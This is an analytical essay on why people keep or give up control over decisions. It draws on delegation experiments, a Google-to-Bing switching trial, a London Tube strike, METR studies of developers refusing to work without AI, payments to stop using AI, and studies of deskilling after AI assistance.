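In all these experiments, some participants gave up choices they could have kept. *When Decisions Require Consideration, People Give Up Control* (Dykstra, Exley and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people do this to avoid thinking. Participants faced a series of small investment problems. In one, they could take a guaranteed $2 or one of several coin tosses: $3 or $1.50, $4 or $1, and so on up to $6 or nothing. They could pay 25 cents to choose for themselves, or pay nothing and accept the choice of "Pat", another participant, who had made the most common choices in an earlier round of the study. They didn't know what Pat had chosen.

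One group had already solved every problem, and anyone who paid the fee got their earlier answer. This group gave the choice to Pat 31 percent of the time. A second group saw the problems for the first time and had to pick an option if they kept the choice. They gave it up 55 percent of the time. A third group had solved the problems before but had to pick again, and they gave up the choice 46 percent of the time. Inexperience can explain at most the 9-point gap between the second and third groups. The 15-point gap between the first and third groups comes from asking people to reconsider a problem they had already solved.

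The gap appeared in each version of the comparison:

| Who decides if the participant gives up the choice | An earlier answer stands | The participant must choose for the first time |
|---|---|---|
| Pat, main experiment | 31% | 55% |
| Pat, separate sample | 37% | 56% |
| Chance | 21% | 36% |
| Pat, whose exact choice participants could see | 60% | 68% |

An alternative explanation is that people become attached to an answer they have already given, much as students given a mug are reluctant to sell it. Two results suggest that this isn't the full explanation. Participants who had to choose again delegated about as often whether or not they were reminded on screen of their earlier answer. In another experiment, nobody had an earlier answer. Some participants had to name the option they would pick in every problem, even if they delegated the choice, so delegating saved them no thought. They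 delegated 43 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent among those who could skip the thinking. This gap is smaller than the original one, so attachment may explain some of the original gap.

This last design resembles active choice, in which people must pick an option and there is no default. Researchers have also used active choice in the field, with Google users who were offered Bing. Making everyone think about the options removes one reason to hand over the decision.

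Some people also give up time to distance themselves from an uncomfortable decision. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, participants divided $10 between themselves and another person, and could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer if they accepted a much longer experiment. About 35 percent did, and they gave significantly less. The paper attributes this to the AI making selfishness feel less uncomfortable, but people who planned to keep more may also have been keener to involve it.

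Dykstra and colleagues' results complicate the usual worry about inertia, which is that people want control and would take it back if it were easier. If we take the figures at face value and assume that having to think never makes anyone keener to decide, participants gave up 31 percent of choices even when keeping them took no thought, and would have kept 45 percent whether or not that took thought. They wanted to keep the remaining 24 percent only if doing so took no thought.

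The rule for exit offers, *S* − *A* > *c*, can accommodate this if we split *S*, the value of making the decision oneself, into three parts:

*S* = *r* + *d* − *k*,

where *r* is the value of the result they would get, *d* the value of deciding and *k* the burden of thinking it through. Suppose that a person and their agent would find equally good internet contracts, worth 80 dollars a year either way. The person enjoys being in charge, which is worth 10, but comparing contracts is a chore that costs them 25. *S* is then 65, less than the agent's 80, so they stay even when switching is free. If they could take the decision back by confirming a provider they had already chosen, *k* would be close to zero, *S* would be about 90, and they would leave.

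A costless exit removes the switching cost *c* once, but *k* returns at every contract renewal. Someone who stays because of *k* is getting something they want, and if they understand what the agent does and could do it themselves, it seems fair to call this endorsement. The endorsement is fairly thin, since they may have no view on how the agent decides as long as it is competent. Dykstra and colleagues' participants did care about competence. They were 17 points less likely to give up control when Pat was someone who had made the least common choices.

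People may also give up control because they are doing badly with it. DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues found that ineffective decision-makers gave up their freedom of choice to coercive leaders in return for economic security. In the rule, this is a low *r* rather than a high *k*. Such a person might want better options more than they want to stop choosing.

### From a few pence to a lasting arrangement

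The stakes in these experiments are tiny. On average, Freundt and colleagues' online participants would pay less than seven pence to choose. When the researchers repeated the experiment with about 120 Swiss students and much higher payments, the average price was 43 points, or roughly 0.22 Swiss francs, and 23 percent would pay not to choose. The students earned about 24 francs each, so the pattern also holds for modest sums, but the experiment didn't measure what someone would pay to control something as large as their pension.

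The kind of decision matters too. Schaap and Bosse (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, report three experiments in which 841 people traded control against better outcomes in financial and romantic settings. Both control and outcomes affected what people accepted, but their relative weight changed with the setting. Freundt and colleagues likewise warn against generalising from gambles. For everyday tasks, Wheeler and colleagues found that people wanted more automation if they expected it to save money, and less if they thought it would make their lives less fulfilling, a concern few people would have about a two-dollar investment problem.

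Over time, people could come to value making their own decisions either less or more. An agent that handles a bill for ten years spares its user the same chore many times, so the burden of deciding may count for more than it does in a single session. But the value of deciding may also rise as people hand over more. Freundt and colleagues suggest that autonomy, like an ordinary good, might be worth less at the margin the more of it someone has. Someone who makes a hundred choices a day might happily give one up, but might pay a good deal for another if they made only three. Nobody has tested this with people who have delegated most of their decisions.

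Deciding may become more of a burden the less people do it. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults' dependence on chatbots, describes participants who used them for life decisions. One struggled to decide alone and felt a need to consult a chatbot first. If relying on the chatbot made deciding harder, a refusal to take decisions back would reflect a *k* that the reliance had raised.

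*Trust in interactions with AI systems*, by Suraci, Cubitt and Starmer, gives a little evidence on whether people change their minds about delegating. Participants could delegate gambles to an algorithm over several rounds. Most were happy from the start to use one that maximised the expected payout, and people tended to stick with their choice to delegate or not. Fewer delegated to an algorithm that tried to predict what they themselves would pick. That is a little awkward for the companies that promote personal agents partly on how well they know the user.

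There is little evidence from consequential decisions. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) notes that most studies examine intentions, willingness or self-reported use rather than observed reliance on AI. Even *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), which used a real agent, had 20 computer science students try it for about 45 minutes each. Relief at handing over a choice in such a short session may not last, just as people who approve of an AI's advice during a conversation can regret it later.

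The experiments also differ from exit offers in who holds the decision at the start. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues' participants had made 120 choices alone before an adviser appeared, and Freundt and colleagues' had made ten. Some of the money they gave up to keep control may therefore have come from attachment to what they were already doing. With an exit offer, the AI already has the decision, so the same attachment should make people less likely to take it back. Even if people valued control as much as they did in the laboratory, we should expect more than 27 to 46 percent to leave the decision with the AI.

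## Google users offered Bing: a nearly free exit, tried four ways

*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that gave Google users real offers to switch to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Google handles about 90 percent of the world's web searches and has long argued that competition is "only a click away", which is the revealed-preference argument again.

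In spring 2024 the researchers recruited American adults through Prolific, a site that pays people to take surveys, and 2,354 of them installed a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used on their computer. The analysis covers the 1,461 who searched regularly, had one clear favourite and kept the extension for two months. About 96 percent of them used Google. The trial's public registration, Allcott (2024)'s *Default Effects in Web Search*, left out the design so that participants wouldn't find out what the study was about.

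### The four groups

The researchers randomly assigned Google users to one of four groups. The control group received unrelated instructions about browser bookmarks. The researchers used this group to see whether people switch to Bing on their own.

People in the active choice group had to name the search engine they wanted as their default, and then followed step-by-step instructions for setting it. The survey included the assurance that "whether you change it or not is up to you". This procedure removes inertia, because nobody can overlook the question and switching takes almost no effort, but it doesn't address inexperience, since most of these people had hardly used Bing.

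The default change group could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days and using it for at least 90 percent of their searches. After that, the researchers gave them no instructions about search engines. Anyone who wanted Google back had to remember to change the setting, so inertia now favoured Bing.

Everyone else could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for two weeks. They then had to make the same active choice as the second group, with no money attached. The researchers promised in advance to remind them how to switch, so nobody had to refuse the offer for fear of getting stuck with Bing. They differed from the active choice group mainly in having had the chance to try Bing first.

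| Group | Paid trial of Bing? | Unpaid active choice? | Bing's share of searches at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | No | 1% |
| Active choice | No | Yes | 2.5% |
| Default change | Two days | No | 40% |
| Payment, then choice | Two weeks | Yes | 22% |

The last two shares include people who turned the money down.

### What the plain offer missed

When they had to choose, 1.2 percent of Google users switched to Bing, about two people in a group of 149. The exit offer was free, came with instructions, and was impossible to miss. A researcher who had studied only this group would have concluded that almost all Google users endorse Google.

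More people chose Bing after a paid trial. Of those offered $10, 58 percent switched to Bing for the two weeks, and 33 percent of those who switched kept it when they had to choose again without payment. That is about 19 percent of everyone offered $10, compared with 1.2 percent of those who had to choose without a trial. The 19 percent figure probably underestimates how many people would like Bing, because those who refused the money never tried it. People also don't seem to have kept Bing out of politeness towards the researchers. Among those who earned their payment, across all three amounts, Bing's share of searches was 38 percent in the week after the choice and still 35 percent at the end of the study.

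Many Google users seem to have underrated Bing. Before the trial, those who accepted the $10 rated the two engines' overall quality at −1.4 on a scale from −2 (Google is a lot better) to 2 (Bing is a lot better). After they had used Bing for two weeks, the gap was about a third smaller. For some participants, the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results, so that the links at the bottom of each page came first. These participants rated the relevance of Bing's links only slightly lower than they had before trying it, so they had expected ordinary Bing to be almost as bad as the reversed version.

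In an exit survey, 66 percent of those who chose to stay with Bing said it was better than they had expected, and 57 percent said they had got used to it. People could give both answers, but the two have different implications for consent. If Bing was better than people expected, their earlier loyalty to Google rested partly on a mistake. If they got used to Bing, they may have been right to refuse it at first, and the trial changed what they wanted. When Allcott and colleagues tried versions of their model in which the trial creates a habit, the predicted market shares hardly moved, so a competition regulator can mostly ignore the difference. It still matters to anyone who wants to know whether people agree to an arrangement. Some of Google's own appeal may also be habit, built up over years instead of two weeks.

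Still, most of these people do prefer Google. Two-thirds of those who tried Bing for $10 went back to Google when keeping Bing would have been just as easy. Offering $25 for two weeks raised Bing's share of searches to only 74 percent, so some people wouldn't leave Google even for that much. The plain offer reflected the majority's preference, but it didn't separate people who would have liked Bing from those who preferred Google.

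The experiment also included 65 people who started on Bing. When they had to choose, about 14 percent moved to Google. Google's share was about the same whether or not they first had a paid trial of it, 16 percent with the trial and 18 percent without. The groups are tiny, but the obvious explanation is that a trial matters when people don't know the alternative, and Bing users already know what Google is like.

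### People who stayed by accident

In the default change group, 81 percent accepted $10 for two days of Bing. Among those who then switched, Bing's share of searches fell from 100 percent to 66 percent after a week, 60 percent after two weeks and 46 percent after two months. In a random sample of those still using Bing, about 38 percent said they preferred it, while 42 percent said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort.

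If that sample is typical, of every 100 people who took the two-day deal, 54 were back on Google two months later, about 17 had come to prefer Bing, and about 19 were still using Bing only because they hadn't got round to switching back.

The comparison with the paid two-week trial supports the same conclusion. Of the people who accepted the two-day deal, 46 percent stayed with Bing, compared with 33 percent in the two-week trial. One would expect the two-day rate to be lower, because more people accepted that deal, and they must have included some who were too attached to Google to give it up for two weeks. The most likely reason it was higher is that nobody asked the two-day group to choose.

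Some people seem to put up for months with a search engine they like less, although they could change it in under a minute. A defender of revealed preference might object that anyone who really minded would remember to switch, so the people who stay by accident must be nearly indifferent. Allcott and colleagues considered a version of this idea, in which people sensibly ignore a setting when little is at stake. If it were true, Google users with strong preferences would have noticed that they were on Bing and gone back, and the two trial groups would have ended up with similar shares, but the shares differed by 18 points.

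### How the obstacles combine

The researchers then fitted a model to these results. In the notation used earlier, the share of people who use the alternative to their default is

(1 − *φ*) × Pr(*S* − *A* > *c*),

where *φ* is the share who never think about the matter, *S* now refers to the other search engine and *A* to the default. Trying the other engine corrects *S*.

The estimated switching cost is 0.4 cents per two weeks, which is effectively zero. The estimate for *φ* is 34 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 20 to 41. The median user of Chrome, Google's browser, would want $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, and $2.99 after having tried it. That 21-cent difference changes many people's choice because many are nearly indifferent between the two engines. Paying people $1 gave Bing 31 percent of searches.

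The researchers could use these estimates to simulate removing the obstacles one at a time across the whole American desktop search market, where Bing starts with an 11 percent share.

| What changes | Bing's share |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.1% |
| Everyone makes an active choice, without a trial | 10.9% |
| Everyone knows how good both engines are, but some still never think about switching | 20.3% |
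| Both | 24.2% |

Active choice alone slightly lowers Bing's share, because some people whose browser came with Bing switch to Google. Correcting beliefs alone raises it by about 9 points. Doing both raises it by 13, more than the two separate effects combined. For example, a Google user who would like Bing but has never tried it and never thinks about search engines would switch only if they were both asked to choose and told how good Bing is. Without the information they would choose Google because they think it is better, and without the prompt to choose they wouldn't pay attention to the information.

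If removing one obstacle leads almost nobody to leave, that doesn't show the obstacle was unimportant, because a second one may have been keeping the same people in place. Among Chrome users, the model estimates Google's share at 97 percent when everyone has to choose, and at 82 percent when everyone also knows what Bing is like. By that estimate, about 15 in every 100 people would be counted as content after a plain offer, even though they would leave if they knew more.

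Inattention may also depend on how often a choice comes up. Among people who searched less than the median, estimated *φ* was 38 percent, compared with 17 percent for heavier users, although the second figure is very imprecise. If the pattern is real, inattention should be worse for a choice that comes up once a year, such as an internet contract.

### Choice screens outside the experiment

Regulators have tried active choice on a much larger scale. After the European Commission ruled against Google in 2018, the company added a screen to new Android phones in Europe that made people pick a search engine. In *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2025) estimate that the European measures reduced Google's market share by less than 1 percentage point, which fits the 1.2 percent in the experiment. Measures in Russia and Turkey reduced it by more than 10 points.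 In *The Magical Number 2 Minus Two*, Vasquez Duque (2026) warns against treating those two countries as proof that choice screens work, and notes that the Turkish measure didn't force anyone to choose.

The results for browsers are more encouraging. According to the Takshashila Institution's *Browser Choice vs Defaults* (2026), a study of the European Union's newer choice screens found that after 15 months, Firefox use was 113 percent higher on iPhones and iPads than it would otherwise have been, but only 12 percent higher on Android. The study attributes the stronger effect on Apple devices partly to how the companies implemented the screens. These are relative increases, so a rise from 1 percent of users to 2 percent would count as 100 percent. Even so, the gap between the two systems suggests that the way companies present the choice can matter as much as offering it at all.

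Allcott and colleagues suggest a different order, in which Bing is the default for two weeks and people then have to choose. In their model, this cuts Google's share by 15 points and leaves users about as well off as before. Making Bing the permanent default would cut it by 39 points but leave users worse off by $73 each per year, because so many people who prefer Google would never switch back.

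### A strike that made people try something else

Participants could refuse the paid trial of Bing, and those with the strongest views often did. Many London commuters had no choice about trying another route in February 2014, when a strike closed 171 of the Underground's 270 stations for at least part of two days. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) used travel-card records to follow 18,113 people who took the Underground every working morning, and checked whether those whose journeys were disrupted went back to their old routes.

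Most did. Larcom and colleagues focused on 6,946 people who had made the same journey every morning for two weeks before the strike. A week after it ended, the share using a different route was about 5 percentage points higher among those who had changed their journey during the strike than among those who hadn't. Other ways of identifying who was affected give a difference of 1 to 3 points, though they probably count some affected commuters as unaffected.

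On average, the affected commuters saved about 20 seconds on a 32-minute journey. That average includes everyone who returned to their old route, so if the whole saving went to the one in twenty who changed routes, they gained about six minutes each way. The effect was generally stronger where the Tube map distorts distances most, which suggests that commuters had misjudged their alternatives, much as Google users had misjudged Bing.

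Trying a new route takes effort, but Larcom and colleagues calculated that avoiding it would make sense only if a one-day trial of the best untested route cost a commuter more than £380. That figure depends on rough assumptions about the value of time, and in the published version Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2017) claim only that search costs "alone" are unlikely to explain the behaviour. Still, the £380 estimate would have to be far too high for the effort of one unfamiliar morning to justify not experimenting.

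Larcom and colleagues infer that commuters who kept a new route preferred it, since the old one was available again. Some may instead have kept it by accident after two days, as a good number of people did with Bing, but I doubt this explains much. A browser keeps its setting until somebody changes it, while a commuter has to walk to a station every morning. Some commuters also went back and forth between the old route and the new one before settling, which suggests they were comparing them.

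Tim Willems, one of the researchers, suggested in the University of Cambridge's announcement of the study that people perhaps shouldn't be too frustrated when others sometimes take decisions for them. The strike only weakly supports that, since it helped commuters because it ended after two days and they could then choose any route.

### From search engines to delegated decisions

Someone who switches from Google to Bing replaces one company's product with another but doesn't take back a decision, because users of ordinary search results already decide what to look for, which links to open and what to believe. The difference between searching and delegating to AI is shrinking, since Google now places AI-written answers above the ordinary results. A study described on ProMarket, a site about competition policy, found that these answers reduced clicks to other websites. Even so, someone who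 reads a summary delegates far less than someone who lets an AI agent sign a contract.

Trying Bing is also unusually easy. Google users already have the skills it takes, and they don't have to think any more than before. Someone who takes back managing their internet bill for two weeks has to compare contracts themselves, and may do it badly at first because they are out of practice. They could dislike the trial and hand the job back, even if they would have been glad to keep it after six months. So two weeks, though long enough to get to know Bing, may be far too short to find out what it is like to run one's own affairs again.

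The participants were also paid survey takers, younger and better educated than Americans in general, and all were using desktop computers. People who take surveys for money may be more willing than most to switch search engines for $10. That would affect how many accepted the trial more than their opinion of Bing afterwards.

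## Software developers who would not work without AI

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has twice paid experienced programmers to do about half their tasks without AI, in order to measure how much AI speeds them up. The payment is also an exit offer, because it lets developers take work back from AI one task at a time. By late 2025, many developers were turning that offer down.

### Slower, and convinced they were faster

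*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial, which used the AI tools available from February to June 2025. The 16 developers worked on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. The developers completed 246 tasks, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

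Tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. Developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and after the study they still believed it had cut their time by 20 percent. Screen recordings showed that with AI they wrote less code themselves and instead spent time prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its work. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions.

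Developers could choose whether to use AI on the tasks where METR allowed it. Any who noticed that it slowed them down could have stopped using it without penalty, and the slowdown should then have disappeared. But 69 percent kept using Cursor, the AI code editor METR had provided, after the study ended.

So people may stay with AI because of a mistaken belief about what it does, even when they have plenty of experience of both options. Google users changed their opinion of Bing after using it for two weeks, but these developers were still about as wrong after weeks of alternating between working with and without AI. Searchers can see whether their results are any good, whereas programmers fix each bug only once and never find out how long it would have taken with the other method.

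The developers may have wanted more than speed, though. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort", although another noticed no difference. Becker and colleagues doubt that misjudged speed alone explains why so many kept Cursor. If a developer would knowingly accept slower but easier work, keeping the tool was a sound choice, even if they would have given the wrong reason for it.

The trial was also small. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis, estimates a 66 to 79 percent probability of a slowdown if results varied across repeated trials as much as they do in medical and economic experiments. Those estimates concern early 2025, and the tools have changed greatly since.

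### Refusals in the second study

METR began a new experiment in August 2025, this time paying $50 an hour. It collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, 10 of whom had been in the first trial. In February, METR (2026) reported that the experiment no longer reliably measured AI's effect, mainly because more developers were declining to take part. They didn't want to do half their work without AI, even though they would be paid and could choose the tasks.

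When METR surveyed the developers who did join, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Some were also less likely to finish a task if the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. In the first trial, developers had rarely broken their commitments, and did so about equally often with and without AI.

| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
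|---|---|---|
| First trial: 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second study: 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second study: 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero effect. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the missing developers and tasks were those where people expected AI to help most.

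Suppose 100 tasks would each take two hours without AI, and AI halves the time for 40 of them and doesn't change the rest. Across all 100 tasks, AI saves 20 percent of the time. If developers hold back 30 of the 40 tasks where AI helps, the saving on the remaining 70 is only about 7 percent. The coin flip still gives a fair comparison, but only of the tasks developers submit.

The pay cut also matters. One developer told METR they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose this developer values an hour at $100 and would otherwise do the task with AI, unpaid. At $50 an hour, submitting the task earns $100 if the coin flip results in AI being allowed. If it doesn't, the developer earns $1,000 but loses 18 extra hours worth $1,800. The average is a loss of $350. At the old rate of $150, the average would be a gain of $750.

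A developer could therefore accept the first offer and refuse the second even if neither the tools nor their feelings about manual work had changed. But the lower rate deters them only if they expect AI to save a lot of time. If AI would only cut a task from two and a half hours to two, they would still gain by submitting it. METR likewise attributes the refusals mostly to higher expectations of AI and partly to the pay.

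The same selection would distort the results of an exit offer. Suppose a company paid people to manage their own bills for a month, and most volunteers reported that they coped well. The people who refused might include those who gain most from their agent and those who can no longer manage without it. The volunteers' experience would make leaving look easier than it is for either group, so an average that omits the refusals would leave out part of the result.

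### Four reasons to refuse

Developers might refuse to work without AI because it saves them time, because working without it has become unpleasant, because they are used to it, or because they have lost some skill. Each explanation, taken alone, predicts something different.

| Reason for refusing | Tasks they would hold back | Unaided speed, compared with before they used AI | After several weeks without AI |
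|---|---|---|---|
| AI saves time | Those where it saves the most | The same | They still want it back |
| Manual work is unpleasant | The tedious ones, even if AI saves little time | The same | They still want it back |
| Habit | Many kinds, with little regard to the time saved | The same after a short adjustment | They mind much less |
| Lost skill | Those that need the skill | Slower | They mind less if the skill returns |

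METR's data can't separate these. Nobody timed the tasks that developers withheld. A coin flip also decided whether AI was allowed on each task, so a developer who had just worked unaided might be using AI again the same afternoon, leaving little time for a habit to fade or a skill to come back.

The developers' own explanations are also ambiguous. One compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting "used to taking an Uber". This suggests habit, but walking is also slower and, for many people, less pleasant, and someone who hasn't walked far in years may find it harder than they used to.

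Even a reliable speed-up wouldn't rule out lost skill, because METR measures the time a task takes with AI relative to the time it takes without. In the first trial, a task that took 100 minutes unaided would have taken about 119 with AI. If unaided speed has stayed the same, an 18 percent saving means the task now takes 82 minutes with AI. But the saving would also be 18 percent if the task still took 119 minutes with AI and the unaided time had risen to 145. Experienced programmers are unlikely to have slowed that much within a year, though a smaller decline could explain part of the change. Becker and colleagues raised the possibility of such a decline in the one developer in the first trial with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, who worked faster with AI.

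The main reason is probably that the tools had become much more useful. After talking with participants, METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than it had a year earlier. METR (2026) also analysed transcripts of seven of its technical staff working with the coding agent Claude Code that January, and estimated time savings of a factor of 1.5 to 13. The researcher responsible calls these estimates a soft upper bound, and notes that a tenfold time saving on the tasks people give to AI doesn't make those people ten times as productive.

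Evidence from companies also supports METR's view. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 firms and found that both AI assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but the gains carried over only partly to the amount of software produced. With agents, code reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. A developer may therefore be right that AI saves them time, even though colleagues spend more time reviewing the code. An exit offer made only to the developer would miss those colleagues' views.

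Some developers who refuse to work without AI may be right that it helps them but wrong about how much. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. METR could inspect the public output of two of the seven people with the most extreme answers, and is confident that both overstated the gain.

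METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, November 30, 2026) describes a pilot in which everyone had eight hours to make the same piece of software run faster. METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because everyone had the same task and an AI to help, developers had much less reason to refuse to take part. But the comparison can't show how either group would have done without AI, or whether anyone would have been willing to work without it.

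### The price of going without

Economists have tried to measure attachment to AI by asking how much money people would need to give it up. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey that asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a random amount between $1 and $500. The estimated average price was $124.50, up from $98 in July 2025, but the median was about $11. About 12 percent of respondents rejected even $500. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker of the same measure, also titled *What is generative AI worth?*, shows that individual valuations fell slightly between March and July 2026.

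Half of users say they would give up AI for a month for roughly the price of lunch, while a small group wouldn't do so for hundreds of dollars. Frequent users and people who use AI for work want more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues interpret these sums as the benefit people get from AI, but note that they don't account for addiction or lost expertise. This is a serious gap for an exit offer, because a person who can no longer write a difficult letter unaided may ask for more than someone who just finds AI handy. A rising price could mean that the tools have improved or that people have become more dependent on them.

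In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29 percent of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence because answers varied widely, some exceeded the respondent's entire estimated salary, and employers rather than workers receive much of the value. METR suggests a version in which respondents would have a chance of actually losing access for a month, so that a careless answer could have consequences.

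In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues did pay people to stop using AI assistants. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. Participants stopped for two weeks or, in the control group, one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether participants had sent messages to ChatGPT from any device.

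Among those who completed the final survey, 81 percent of the two-week group and 92 percent of the one-day group had followed the rules. The two-week group was more likely to complete the survey (86 percent versus 74 percent), perhaps because having $80 at stake, rather than less than $6, kept more people in the study after they joined.

Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the control group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and saw more people in person. Their working hours didn't change significantly. Some asked relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. The study didn't measure whether people had expected these effects. If they hadn't, the price they were willing to accept beforehand didn't reflect everything they stood to gain.

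Two weeks after the experiment, the people who had stopped for longer reported using AI considerably less than the control group. About half of all participants also shared their ChatGPT records, which showed no significant difference between the groups. The records are noisy and cover only ChatGPT, so the self-reports may be accurate. Participants may also have misjudged their own use of AI, as METR's developers did in 2025.

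Zhao and colleagues' sample has the same gap as METR's, because it excludes anyone who wouldn't stop for $40 a week. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) describes an attempt to study more dependent users. The researchers recruited 11 people in South Korea who relied on AI language models and paid them about $48 to keep a diary while trying to do without them. Participants could quit whenever they felt unable to continue, and the researchers excluded one for not following the protocol. But all of them had agreed to try, and the AI users in the American survey who turned down even $500 for a month without AI would presumably not have joined either study.

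## Offers made after a skill is lost or was never learned

The best-known evidence that professionals may get worse at a task after routinely doing it with AI comes from doctors at four Polish endoscopy centres. The doctors could not choose when to work without AI, because the equipment switched it on or off according to the date. If professionals do get worse, a costless offer to take the task back can still be a bad one to accept.

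### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

In late 2021 the Polish centres installed an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,443 colonoscopies done without the AI, some in the three months before it arrived and the rest in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had about 28 years' experience on average. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent, a drop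 of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This was an observational study, so other changes around the same time could have caused the decline. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to see more people from their waiting lists, and they did almost twice as many diagnostic colonoscopies as before. The doctors may have hurried, and the study did not record how long they spent looking. The later patients were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, who have a higher risk. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

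*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that detection of advanced adenomas didn't fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill. But doctors found only about six of these per hundred procedures, so a moderate decline could easily have gone unnoticed. Budzyń and colleagues, replying to letters about the study, said they had designed it to generate hypotheses rather than settle the matter.

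A Norwegian trial has since found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. They counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, as a stand-in for the adenoma rate.

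| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its starting rate. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval excludes a decline as large as the Polish estimate, although the two studies measured different things. The inexperienced doctors' result is harder to interpret, because they had at least one more year of practice by the last phase, and ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill.

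The studies also differ in that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they were tested, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear once the AI is gone. The experienced Norwegians may also have had little to lose, since the AI hadn't improved their results.

A three-year Japanese study supports the Norwegian result. Doctors' unaided detection kept improving while they also used AI, according to *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the study. The letter also reports a different problem, which is that doctors found more large adenomas without AI than with it, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. It suggests that the AI may distract doctors by pointing out trivial growths.

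### Randomised trials of unaided performance

Outside medicine, researchers have randomly assigned some people to use AI and then tested everyone without it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave adults a set of fraction problems and gave some of them a chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Those who had used the chatbot did worse. The first version of the experiment exaggerated the gap, because it excluded people who couldn't do fractions from the control group but kept those who had relied on the chatbot's answers. The second version fixed this by testing people beforehand, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found a gap of 13 points.

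Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks with a programming library they had never used and then quizzed them on it. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews this trial and several others. In one, Bastani and colleagues gave high-school students an ordinary chatbot for maths practice. In another, Barcaui gave people a surprise test 45 days after they had studied with or without a chatbot.

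Two recent trials found no harm from AI use. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates spend 35 minutes learning about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, with or without AI. They tested the students again a week later. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) tested people immediately after they lost access to an AI assistant.

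| Trial | Participants | Unaided result of the AI group, compared with the control group | When tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | 585 adults | 71% of problems solved, against 77% | At once |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 developers | 50% on the quiz, against 67% | At once |
| Bastani and colleagues, in Fan | About 1,000 students | Exam scores 17% lower | After the practice sessions |
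| Barcaui, in Fan | 120 people | 11 points lower | 45 days later |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 undergraduates | 5 points higher | A week later |
| *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* | Adults with more or less education | No sign of harm; modest gains for the less educated | At once |

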